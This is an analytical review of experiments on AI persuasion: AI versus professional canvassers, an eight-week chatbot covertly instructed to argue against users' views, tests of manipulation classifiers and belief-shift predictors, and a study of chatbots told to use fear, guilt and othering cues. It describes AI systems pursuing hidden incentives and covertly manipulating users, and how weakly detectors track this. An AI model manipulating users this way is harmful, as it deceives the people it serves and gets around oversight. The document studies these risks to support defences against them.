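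Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how much AI and professional canvassers changed people's beliefs and donations. The canvassers moved beliefs by 6.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale, relative to a neutral chat, and the AI models moved them by 5.9 points more. In the donation experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6p, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p.

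The AI's lead over the canvassers was therefore larger for donations than for beliefs. But the two experiments used different instructions for the AI and different participants, so they can't show whether the people who change their minds are also the ones who donate.

Akbulut and colleagues also included petition, donation and investment tasks in their experiments. Participants' choices in these tasks are less likely than slider ratings to reflect only politeness, although someone might still give up 21p to please a researcher. It would be risky to assume that the same chatbots could change how someone votes or invests their savings.

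### How long the effect lasts

Most studies take the second rating within minutes of the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their 2025 study and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The comparison with human persuaders had a longer follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues got new ratings from 2,782 people who had taken part in the belief experiments five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

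Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect which lasts for months is hard to explain as people saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear. That's a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 points could have been real changes of mind that wore off, or not changes of mind at all.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot that tried to persuade them. To study what happens in ordinary use, Velez and colleagues built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

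For the next eight weeks, 1,422 participants used a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone). It was to do this whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, but only once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The other participants used the normal version, and 632 of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income at the end of the eight weeks.

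Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question as a hypothetical vote, counting only people who expressed support as voting yes. By this measure, covert argument changed 1% of votes and the open conversation changed 21%. The margin of error for the 1% figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect may well be zero.

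One reason for the difference is that the chatbot seldom mentioned basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people who had the covert version never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added features partway through to encourage talk about the economy. The instruction raised the share of people who received a persuasive message by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the rarity of the subject explains only part of the difference.

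The covert messages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 for the open messages.

The timing of the ratings also matters, because participants gave them immediately after the open conversation but days or weeks after most of the covert messages. Among people whose last opportunity to receive a message on the topic came within 24 hours of the survey, the effect on those who received one was about 0.14 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the data and warn against treating it as causal, but the result is consistent with other studies in which effects faded.

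Demand effects could account for some of the rest, since people found it very easy to tell that the open conversation was meant to persuade them. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) reports bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations from deliberate attempts to create demand effects in 11 standard tasks. An effect of that size would explain about a third of the 0.36.

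The 21% estimates the effect of a persuasive chatbot on someone who has agreed to discuss a policy with it, whereas the 1% also depends on how often the subject comes up. Velez and colleagues designed their instruction to avoid suspicion, and a company less concerned about detection could have used a stronger one. Even this mild instruction made users slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it. The researchers planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the initial effect was so small.

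### Do trials miss how persuasion works?

The communication researchers Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most trials treat persuasion too narrowly, as a short-term change in one person's mind caused by a single message. They see it as a process that unfolds over time and depends on what people think the chatbot is and whose interests they believe it serves.

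In transcripts of conversations with DebunkBot, a chatbot that tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories, some participants resisted because they thought the chatbot was naive. One complained that it saw "everything as sunshine and rainbows". An average change in belief doesn't show why these participants resisted, and another user might have read the same message as expert advice.

Wardle and colleagues accept that randomised trials remain essential, and it's hard to see what could replace them. A participant who explains in a transcript why she resisted may be right, but she can't know what she would have believed without the conversation. Trials can also last longer than a single session, as the eight-week study did, and measure more than opinions, as the donation experiment did. A trial is still valid when every conversation takes its own course, because random assignment gives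 the average effect of talking to that chatbot.

Randomised trials are better at measuring a chatbot's effect than at explaining it. Researchers can assign people at random to a chatbot, but they don't assign its individual sentences, which depend partly on what each user writes and how much they resist. A trial can therefore give a sound estimate of how persuasive a chatbot is without showing whether its manipulative wording contributed to the effect.

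## Do classifier scores predict belief change? A test on 1,035 conversations

Testing whether manipulative wording goes together with belief change requires a transcript and a measured belief shift from the same person. Shen and colleagues collected both from 1,035 people in the US and the UK for their PUPPET project. They ran existing manipulation classifiers on the transcripts and checked whether beliefs had shifted more in conversations with higher scores.

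Each participant chose an everyday question to ask a chatbot, such as "Should I start investing?" They completed a questionnaire about their personality, values and circumstances, then used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate a statement related to their question. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even when the risk is high. They then discussed the question with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns and rated the statement again.

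Shen and colleagues assigned participants at random to one of six versions of the chatbot:

| Instructions to GPT-4o | Tailor replies to the participant's profile | Keep replies generic |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the user toward a harmful hidden incentive | Condition 1 | Condition 3 |
| Steer the user toward a prosocial hidden incentive | Condition 2 | Condition 4 |
| Give balanced pros and cons | Condition 5 | Condition 6 |

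The harmful incentives included selling products, collecting personal data and making the user dependent on the chatbot. Each had a prosocial counterpart, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping.

In conditions 1 to 4, GPT-4o also had a menu of manipulative tactics. For every reply, the software drew three tactics at random: one that works on emotions, one on attention and one on social norms. A menu might be guilt, scarcity and an appeal to authority. GPT-4o could use one of the three or none.

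No group had a hidden incentive without the menu, so comparing the groups can't separate the effect of the tactics from the effect of one-sided advice. The random menus could help, because guilt happened to appear on them more often for some participants than for others. If guilt appeals matter, those participants' beliefs should have moved by a different amount on average. Comparing these participants with the others would estimate the effect of offering GPT-4o a tactic, and it wouldn't require a classifier.

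Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction. Rating errors could account for much of that, since errors of 10 points would produce an average absolute shift of 11.3 even if nobody changed their mind. The signed shifts had a median near zero and a standard deviation of about 22 points. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 115 people with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the chatbot, and the average absolute shift was 15.8 points. GPT-4o therefore doesn't seem unusual in how far people's ratings moved, but 115 conversations are too few to test classifiers precisely.

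### Nine scores and one weak correlation

Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o score all 1,035 conversations using prompts from earlier work. They used Spearman's *ρ* for the rating scales and the point-biserial correlation for the yes-or-no detectors. The intervals in the last column are approximations based on the sample size.

| Score | Scale | Correlation with absolute shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
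| PersuSafety, overall persuasiveness | 1 to 5 | 0.137 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| PersuSafety, any unethical strategy | Yes or no | −0.023 | −0.08 to 0.04 |
| Ethics, truthfulness | 1 to 5 | 0.004 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Ethics, authenticity | 1 to 5 | −0.049 | −0.11 to 0.01 |
| Ethics, fairness | 1 to 5 | 0.018 | −0.04 to 0.08 |
| Ethics, average of the three | 1 to 5 | −0.021 | −0.08 to 0.04 |
| AI-LieDAR | −1, 0 or 1 | 0.007 | −0.05 to 0.07 |
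| CLAIM | Yes or no | 0.039 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| MentalManip | Yes or no | −0.022 | −0.08 to 0.04 |

Only the persuasiveness rating had a correlation clearly different from zero: 0.137 with absolute shift. With nine tests, one will often pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, but a correlation this large would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 samples of this size. It is still very weak, accounting for about 2% of the variation in how participants rank by absolute shift. In a random pair of conversations, the one with the higher persuasiveness rating would have the larger absolute shift roughly 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rating's correlation with signed shift was 0.095.

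This score is also a doubtful manipulation classifier, because the judge had to rate how persuasive the conversation was, not whether it was manipulative. PersuSafety's other score, which records whether the chatbot used any unethical strategy, had no detectable correlation with absolute shift. GPT-4o produced both scores from the same transcripts, and the intervals around the two correlations don't overlap. The quality of the belief ratings can't explain that difference, because both correlations use the same ratings.

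Shen and colleagues attribute the persuasiveness rating to PersuSafety in their results table, but in their text they credit Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), whose paper *How Do LLMs Persuade?* is about a different technique. The table is probably right, since PersuSafety includes an effectiveness rating from 1 to 5.

### How strong a link could the data hide?

A correlation near zero might mean that there is no relation, or that the study was too small or too noisy to find one. This study was large enough, because with 1,035 conversations the 95% interval for a correlation near zero extends only about 0.06 on either side (1.96 / √(*n* − 3)). Leaving aside the persuasiveness rating, the highest upper limit of any interval is 0.10, for the CLAIM prompt. The data therefore rule out a strong link between these scores and the measured absolute shifts.

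A yes-or-no detector that flags very few or nearly all conversations will have a low correlation even if its flags are informative. Suppose absolute shifts were half a standard deviation (about 8 points) larger in flagged conversations than in the rest. The correlation would be 0.24 if the detector flagged half the conversations, but only 0.11 if it flagged 5% of them.

Shen and colleagues' table doesn't include flag rates. A difference of 8 points would be compatible with the CLAIM result if that prompt flagged at most 4% or at least 96% of conversations. The same difference would be compatible with the MentalManip result only if that prompt flagged less than 1% or more than 99%.

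Noise is a more serious concern. Random errors in either the scores or the ratings pull a correlation toward zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true values, its size follows from the reliability of the two measures:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

A rough guess for the reliability of the classifier scores is 0.47, the level of agreement between the two people who named the tactics in a sample of Shen and colleagues' transcripts. GPT-4o may be more or less consistent than they were.

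For the outcome, suppose again that each slider rating has an error of 10 points. The variance of the signed shifts is 22², or 484, and the errors in the two ratings contribute 200 of it. The reliability of the signed shifts is therefore 284 / 484, or 0.59. Ignoring the direction of the shifts lowers the reliability further, to about 0.31 if the shifts are normally distributed around zero.

With these figures, the square root is √(0.47 × 0.31), or 0.38, so a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as 0.19. That is well above the intervals for the eight scores other than persuasiveness, so the data rule out a true correlation of 0.5 for those eight even with this much noise. The largest true correlation the data allow for them is 0.10 / 0.38, or 0.26. For a true correlation of 0.5 to show up as 0.10, both reliabilities would have to be as low as 0.2.

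The corrected figure also overstates how well the classifier would predict belief change in practice. It estimates how well an error-free classifier would match error-free measurements of belief, but a developer has to use the classifier with its errors. Correcting only for errors in the belief measurements gives the relevant upper limit, which is 0.10 / √0.31, or 0.18.

Attenuation also accounts only for random errors. A judge model that scores profanity as manipulation repeats that error every time it reads the same transcript, so its scores can be very consistent and still measure something other than manipulation.

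### Borrowed prompts

Researchers designed most of these prompts for other kinds of text, such as film dialogue or courtroom transcripts. In Liu and colleagues' PersuSafety simulations, the persuading model makes an explicit request, which the target model must accept or reject within 15 turns. Some target models have deliberately vulnerable personalities, such as "gullible" or "conflict-averse". In PUPPET, a real person asks for advice and nobody makes a formal request.

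AI-LieDAR is probably the worst fit, because Su and colleagues designed it for a judge that also knows the facts the chatbot is hiding.

The prompts may therefore have failed to detect manipulation. Comparing scores between conditions would help check this. If a detector gave no higher scores in the four conditions with hidden incentives and tactic menus than in the two with balanced advice, it was not detecting manipulation in these conversations. Its zero correlation with belief shift would then not be evidence about whether manipulation works. There is some reason to suspect this problem, because Smith and colleagues' classifier agreed with human labellers at close to chance level on the same set of tactics.

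Shen and colleagues acknowledge that detecting manipulation is worthwhile in itself, and that a detector can do it well even if its scores correlate weakly with belief shift. They conclude that existing judges are "linguistic classifiers" and should not be treated as "behavioral predictors". That is a fair description of the prompts they tested on these conversations, but it is less certain to hold for a classifier trained on advice conversations and shown to be accurate on them.

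### Shifts without a direction

Measuring belief change as absolute shift makes its relation to classifier scores harder to find, even with a good classifier. Suppose the chatbots with harmful incentives raised every participant's agreement with the investing statement by 10 points, and the chatbots with prosocial incentives lowered it by 10. A classifier that flagged all the harmful conversations and none of the prosocial ones would predict the direction of every shift correctly. But its scores would have no relation to absolute shift, because everyone moved by 10 points.

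Signed shift also has a problem in this experiment, because rises and falls in belief would cancel out within the flagged conversations. The prosocial chatbots could use the same tactics as the harmful ones, so a classifier based only on wording should flag both.

A better outcome would be the shift toward the chatbot's aim, counted as positive when a participant moved in that direction, whether up or down. Unlike absolute shift, it would distinguish people who gave in to a guilt appeal from people who resented it and moved the other way. It works only for the four conditions in which the chatbot had an aim, so the two with balanced advice would need separate treatment.

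### Asking a model to predict the shift

Because the classifiers did poorly, Shen and colleagues also tested belief-shift predictors, models that forecast how far a person's belief moved. They gave four language models the statement, the participant's starting rating and the whole conversation. Each model had to explain in two to four sentences how the conversation probably affected the participant, then forecast the final rating as a whole number. The predicted shift is the forecast minus the starting rating.

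| Model | Correlation (*r*) with signed shift | RMSE | Average size of error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 19.98 | 14.33 | −1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 | 21.92 | 16.55 | +2.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 21.26 | 15.87 | +2.14 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.384 | 21.29 | 15.64 | −0.13 |

Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count heavily.

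The correlations are far higher than those of the manipulation classifiers. A model with a correlation of 0.46 would correctly rank two random participants by signed shift about 65% of the time.

The errors are less impressive. Predicting the average shift for everyone, regardless of the conversation, would give an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the shifts, or about 22 points. GPT-4o's RMSE was 2 points lower than that, and Llama's was barely lower. Predicting no change for anyone would give a mean absolute error of 15.7 points. Only GPT-4o clearly did better than this. DeepSeek did about as well, and Gemini and Llama did slightly worse.

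Llama could have a respectable correlation and such large errors because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. After the best possible rescaling, predictions with this correlation would have an RMSE of 22 × √(1 − 0.436²), or about 19.8, compared with Llama's 21.9. Llama tends to predict too high, but subtracting 2.8 points from every forecast would lower the RMSE only to 21.7. Most of the excess error comes from forecasts that vary too much between people. All four models are old by now, and newer ones may do better.

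Shen and colleagues ran the test again with each participant's demographics, personality, values and attitudes to AI added to the prompt. This raised DeepSeek's correlation from 0.384 to 0.424 and changed the other three models' correlations by less than 0.01. It reduced the upward bias of Gemini and Llama but made GPT-4o and DeepSeek predict even lower.

They interpret GPT-4o's average error of −1.27 as a tendency to treat people's beliefs as more stable than they are. The figure doesn't establish that, because positive and negative errors cancel out in the average. If one participant moves up by 20 points and another moves down by 20, a model that predicts +5 and −5 underestimates both changes by 15 points, yet its average error is zero. To test for this tendency, researchers would have to compare the average size of the predicted shifts with the average size of the real ones, regardless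 of direction.

The correlations also varied between conditions. GPT-4o's correlation was highest, at 0.54, in condition 1 (personalised chatbot, harmful incentive). All four models had their lowest correlations, from 0.18 to 0.34, in condition 2 (personalised chatbot, prosocial incentive). Shen and colleagues suggest that belief shifts are easier to predict when the manipulation is more overt.

The error sizes don't support this very well, because they did not differ significantly between conditions for three of the four models. A correlation can rise just because people's shifts vary more. If well-calibrated predictions were equally accurate in two groups, with an RMSE of 18 in each, the correlation would be about 0.69 in the group whose shifts had a standard deviation of 25 and about 0.32 in the group where it was 19.

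Only Llama made significantly larger errors for harmful incentives than for prosocial ones, because it predicted too much change. An auditor using Llama would therefore overestimate a harmful chatbot's effect. A bias that was the same for every chatbot would matter much less, because it would cancel out when the auditor compared two chatbots.

### What the starting rating reveals

Shen and colleagues conclude that the predictors substantially outperform the manipulation classifiers, but they scored the predictors on signed shift and the classifiers mainly on absolute shift. This difference doesn't explain the whole gap, because the persuasiveness rating, for which they report both, had a correlation of only 0.095 with signed shift. However, the predictors also had each participant's starting rating, which can predict shifts by itself.

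Suppose that starting ratings average 50 with a standard deviation of 25, and that the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10. A participant who rates her belief at 90 is more likely to have overshot it than undershot it, because beliefs near 80 are more common than beliefs near 100. The reliability of the rating is 1 − 100/625, or 0.84, so if the conversation has no effect, her second rating will average 50 + 0.84 × 40, or 83.6, which is 6.4 points lower. Regression to the mean will also make someone who starts at 10 appear to move up by 6.4 points on average.

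The correlation that it produces takes only a few steps to derive:

1. The first rating is the participant's belief plus an error, *e*₁.
2. The second rating is her belief, plus any real change, plus a new error, *e*₂.
3. The measured shift is the second rating minus the first, or the real change + *e*₂ − *e*₁.
4. The error *e*₁ raises the first rating and lowers the shift by the same amount. If the real change is unrelated to the starting belief, nothing else connects the two, so their covariance is minus the variance of *e*₁.
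5. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation:

correlation = −(error SD)² / (SD of starting ratings × SD of shifts)

With a standard deviation of 25 for the starting ratings and 22 for the shifts, errors of 10 points give a correlation between the two of −100 / 550, or −0.18. Errors of 12 points give −0.26, and errors of 14 points give −0.36. The minus sign means that high ratings tend to fall and low ratings tend to rise. A forecaster who predicted this pattern using only the starting ratings, without reading the conversations, would make predictions that correlate with the real shifts at roughly 0.2 to 0.35.

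The true figure could be higher, because a participant who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but fall by 95, and because people with extreme opinions may really become more moderate after discussing them. It would be lower if starting ratings were more spread out than this example assumes, or if conversations tended to move people further toward the side they already favoured.

The statement being rated also helps a forecaster. Shen and colleagues found that 23.1% of the variance in starting ratings came from differences between the statements. A rating of 90 is more likely to contain a large upward error if most people rate that statement at 40 than if they rate it at 85. A language model that can roughly estimate how people usually rate a statement could use this, again without the conversation.

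Shen and colleagues don't report how well the starting rating alone would predict belief change. Anyone with both ratings for each participant could check this with a few lines of code, and Shen and colleagues have released a public dataset. Another test would be to rerun the same prompts with the conversations removed.

Even without that baseline, the starting rating probably doesn't explain all of the correlation between forecasts and shifts. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.46 corresponds to about 21% of the variance in shifts. If the starting rating alone reached 0.36, it would explain 13%, so GPT-4o's forecasts would add at least 8 percentage points from the statement and the conversation. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives a minimum of only 2 percentage points. If rating errors are closer to 10 points than 14, the minimums rise to 18 percentage points for GPT-4o and 11 for DeepSeek.

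Giving the predictors the starting rating also makes it unsafe to correct their results for attenuation. The formula requires errors that are unrelated to the predictors' scores. But the starting rating contains *e*₁, which is also part of the shift they had to predict, so some of their success may come from predicting measurement error.

Another advantage of a predictor is that it can use the participant's own messages. If she writes that she hadn't thought of a point and will look into it, the predictor should forecast a larger shift. Her answer is irrelevant to a judge checking for guilt appeals. This is a good reason to use predictors after a conversation, but they would be less useful for checking a reply before the chatbot sends it.

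### Reading persuasion from a model's activations

Jaipersaud and colleagues tried another way of predicting outcomes from a conversation, using linear probes. When a language model processes text, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input instead of the text. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, for example that the listener has been persuaded. Training the probe sets only these weights and leaves the language model unchanged.

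Jaipersaud and colleagues trained their persuasion probe on activations from the small model Llama 3.2 3B, using about 200 conversations written by GPT-4o, half of them successful. They then tested it on conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. Success was defined by the listener's decision to donate rather than by a rating.

The probe could track a conversation turn by turn. In one failed attempt at persuasion, its estimated probability of success dropped sharply when the listener said "I just can't see doing that", then rose again at the end when the two exchanged pleasantries such as "Have a nice day!" Across the whole set, the probe was most accurate around the middle of a conversation, when people tended to make up their minds. Prompting Llama directly also worked best at about that point, but probes need much less compute when the model has already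 processed the text.

These results are hard to compare with those of Shen and colleagues. Most of the charity conversations had ended in a donation, so Jaipersaud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to produce more unsuccessful examples. Part of the probe's accuracy might therefore come from distinguishing machine-written refusals from human conversation. The charity task is also easier, because a listener asked for money usually says yes or no. A participant in PUPPET could move the slider by 20 points without telling the chatbot they had changed their mind.

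## Does more manipulative language produce more influence? A test with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues tested more directly whether manipulative wording changes minds, which the correlations in Shen and colleagues' study can't show. They randomly assigned people to one of two versions of a chatbot. Both versions had the same goal, but the researchers instructed only one to use manipulative cues. If manipulative language makes a chatbot more influential, the version with that instruction should change more beliefs.

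The chatbot was Gemini 3 Pro, and the participants were crowd workers: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. The researchers ran nine experiments, one for each country in each of three domains (public policy, finance and health). They divided the participants into three groups of roughly equal size:

- With explicit steering, the chatbot had a covert goal, such as turning the participant against a policy, and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative cues.
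- With non-explicit steering, the chatbot had the covert goal alone. Its instructions also told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- The control group had no chatbot and read information cards, which they turned over on the screen.

The two chatbots may have differed in more than their cues. Akbulut and colleagues mention the ban on deception only for non-explicit steering. If the other chatbot was allowed to make false claims, those could have given it an advantage unrelated to guilt or fear.

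In the policy experiments, each person in the control group read cards with six arguments for the same side, some strongly worded. A labeller looking for appeals to fear might well flag the headings of two cards against a national minimum wage in India, "Wrecking the informal sector" and "The enforcement nightmare". Because the cards were also one-sided, the chatbot's advantage over them is smaller than its whole effect.

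### The tasks

Participants gave a rating, either talked to the chatbot for at least five turns or read the cards, and then gave the rating again. Afterwards, they had two chances to act on their opinion, one of which cost them money.

| Domain | Rating from 0 to 100 | Commitment without money | Commitment with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy | Sign a petition | Donate some of a bonus to a campaign group |
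| Finance | Share of an imaginary sum to put in each of two funds | Ask to consult a financial adviser | Stake a bonus on the chosen split |
| Health | Preference between two supplements | Ask to consult a health adviser | Give up some of a bonus for a trial supply |

The policies were real subjects of debate. A British participant might discuss whether the police should use live facial recognition, and an Indian one whether cash payments should replace farm subsidies. The researchers invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and participants couldn't leave the browser window to look them up. Afterwards, the researchers explained in a video that these were made up, and used a quiz to check that people understood.

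The finance and health tasks each involved a trade-off. In the US and the UK, the safer fund might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, while the riskier fund might gain or lose 25%. One sleep supplement worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning. The other took at least an hour but had few side effects.

None of these choices was clearly bad for the participant. In the investment task, people in the US and the UK received an extra $1 or £1, which they could keep or stake on their strategy. The stake would supposedly double, stay the same or halve, depending on past market data. If the three results were equally likely, £1 would return about £1.17 on average, so staking it would be a reasonable bet. Akbulut and colleagues explain that causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical, and they treat small concessions as an indicator of the risk.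 In Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

The behavioural outcomes are also less independent of the ratings than they look. Participants only saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and a signature counted only if it supported the chatbot's side, so someone who remained unconvinced could not add to the count, however willing they were to sign. A chatbot that changes opinions will therefore tend to collect more signatures even if it has no separate effect on people's willingness to act. The investment outcome, as defined, doesn't require the participant's strategy to favour the fund that the chatbot promoted, so a higher rate of investing might reflect greater confidence after a conversation rather than compliance.

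### Strengthening and flipping

Akbulut and colleagues counted strengthened beliefs and "flips", in which a person's belief crossed the midpoint. They counted flips only among people who began on the opposite side from the chatbot, and strengthened beliefs only among everyone else, including those who began at exactly 50.

To count as strengthened, a rating had to move at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who started at 60 had to reach 80, but someone who started at 96 only had to reach 98, which could easily happen by accident. Such accidents should be about equally common in all three groups, so they don't favour either chatbot, but they make real differences harder to see.

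### Public policy: three times the cues

Akbulut and colleagues ran their LLM judge only on the policy conversations, so they can relate cues to outcomes only in the policy experiments.

| Public policy | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one cue | Not counted | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Belief strengthened | 46.8% | 55.1% | 56.2% |
| Belief flipped | 31.5% | 45.7% | 49% |
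| Signed the petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Donated | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |

The instruction to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with a manipulative cue. The most frequent cues included appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering and maligning. But beliefs strengthened in 371 of 660 eligible participants with explicit steering and 377 of 684 without it, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. None of the four differences between the two chatbots was statistically significant.

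Both chatbots did better than the cards on three of the four outcomes. On the fourth, donations, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. For strengthening, the odds were 371 to 289 with explicit steering and 312 to 354 with cards, an odds ratio of 1.46. The odds ratio for non-explicit steering was 1.39, so the chatbot had most of its advantage over the cards even without being instructed to manipulate.

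Non-explicit steering produced cues in 8.8% of replies and gained 8.3 points over the cards. If cues accounted for all of this advantage and each additional cue had the same effect, explicit steering should have gained more than 28 points, but it gained 9.4.

The cues may still have had some effect, since the 95% interval around the 1.1-point difference runs from about −4 to +6 points. For flips, the difference was about 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −3 to +9.

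The instruction's average effect also depends on how many more people it exposed to a cue. If cues were scattered at random, someone who got five replies had about a 37% chance of seeing at least one under non-explicit steering (1 − 0.912⁵) and an 84% chance under explicit steering. The instruction would have exposed an extra 47% of participants to a cue. Dividing the 1.1-point difference by 0.47 gives an estimated effect of 2.3 points on those extra participants, with an interval from about −9 to +14. This assumes that the instruction affected beliefs only by exposing more people to cues, and that seeing more than one cue made no further difference. Cues could still have had a moderate effect on the people who saw them, even though the instruction's average effect was small.

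These results are also limited because they all come from one model, Gemini 3 Pro. It was already persuasive without instructions to manipulate, and a model worse at ordinary argument might gain more from appeals to guilt and fear. King writes that DeepMind next plans to study audio, video and images, and how AI agents might manipulate people. It is also exploring how to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

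When a language model played the participant in simulated policy conversations, the judge found cues in 64.5% of replies with explicit steering and 22.3% with non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real people. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that simulated and real participants behave differently in conversation, and note that they could prompt the chatbot to act more adversarially when no real person would read its replies. Simulations may still be useful for ranking prompts or models, since explicit steering produced cues in about three times as many replies as non-explicit steering in both settings, but they would be a poor way to estimate how often real users encounter a cue.

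### Finance and health

The results in the other two domains fit less neatly with the idea that more manipulation makes no difference.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: belief strengthened | 16.8% | 41.7% | 49.1% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35.2% | 62.3% | 65.1% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
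| Health: belief strengthened | 57.7% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46.3% | 40.7% | 55.1% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

Explicit steering did significantly better than non-explicit steering on three of these outcomes: belief strengthening in finance, and both belief measures in health. In health, non-explicit steering also strengthened significantly fewer beliefs than the cards did.

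Explicit steering had more influence than non-explicit steering on all 12 outcomes across the three domains, although the gap for donations was less than a tenth of a point. Combining the participants whose beliefs strengthened or flipped gives a clearer picture than testing each outcome separately. Across the whole study, 55.3% of people changed their beliefs in one of these ways with explicit steering, compared with 49.3% with non-explicit steering, a difference of 6 points with a margin of error of about 2.4. The instruction to manipulate therefore made the chatbot more influential on average. The gap was 2 points in public policy, 5.4 in finance and 11.2 in health.

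The only domain with cue counts is also the one where explicit steering made the least difference to beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues reasonably conclude that propensity is "not consistently predictive" of efficacy, but their results don't show that telling a chatbot to manipulate people has no effect on how many it persuades.

The behavioural results are closer to showing no effect. The largest of the six differences between the two chatbots was 2.4 points, for staking the bonus, and none was significant.

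It is unclear whether manipulative cues produced the extra belief change in finance and health. The instruction may have changed the conversation in other ways, and participants' opinions of the chatbot suggest that it did. They rated it afterwards on a scale from 1 to 5, and the effect of explicit steering on these ratings followed the same order as its effect on beliefs:

| Effect of explicit steering, compared with non-explicit | Public policy | Finance | Health |
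|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating for being knowledgeable | +0.04 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Average rating for being helpful | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.45 |
| People whose belief strengthened or flipped | +2.0 points | +5.4 points | +11.2 points |

Participants rated the health chatbot with non-explicit steering 2.78 for being knowledgeable, compared with 4.32 for the policy chatbot, and found it much more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues think Gemini's built-in safeguards on health may have made it stick closely to the information in its prompt. If so, explicit steering might have helped by making the chatbot less dull. The ratings can't confirm this, because people who changed their minds may have rated the chatbot more highly because of that, and three domains are too few to establish a pattern. Counting cues in the finance and health transcripts would help, but the researchers would first have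 to validate a judge on those subjects.

In public policy, participants did rate the chatbot with explicit steering as less balanced and objective, giving it 3.50 compared with 3.70 for the other one. With nearly 1,200 people in each group, a difference of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

The cards also varied between domains, which makes it hard to say where the chatbot was most influential. The finance cards gave analysts' arguments for and against the funds, and 16.8% of the people who read them strengthened their belief. The health cards were invented reviews from a focus group, such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!", and 57.7% of the people who read them strengthened their belief. King reports that the AI was "least effective" on health topics, but this may partly be because it was compared with such persuasive reviews.

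### The 4.76 figure

The study's largest odds ratio, 4.76, compares explicit steering with the cards on strengthened beliefs in finance. It has been misreported. In a post on X, Robert Youssef wrote that explicitly steered AI was 4.76 times more likely than the cards to "flip investment decisions".

This contains two mistakes. The figure describes people who put even more money into a fund they already preferred, or who had started with an even split. The odds ratio for people who switched to the other fund was 3.44. Both figures are also ratios of odds, not probabilities. Strengthening was 2.9 times as likely as with the cards (49.1% against 16.8%), and switching was 1.9 times as likely (65.1% against 35.2%).

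The study found that explicit steering was more effective than non-explicit steering at changing beliefs about health on both measures, although Youssef wrote that it was less effective.

### Which cues went with belief change

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether participants who received each individual cue in the policy conversations were more likely to change their beliefs or act. Belief change was negatively correlated with appeals to fear and guilt. It was positively correlated with othering and maligning, and with making people doubt their environment, meaning information from the people and institutions around them. The newest version of the paper, from April 2026, corrects a data-filtering error in this analysis, so figures quoted from the first version may differ.

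These results could explain why tripling the number of cues made so little difference, since some cues may have helped the chatbot while others hurt it. But the researchers didn't assign cues at random. The cues a participant received could depend on the topic, the side the chatbot was arguing for, and the participant's own messages.

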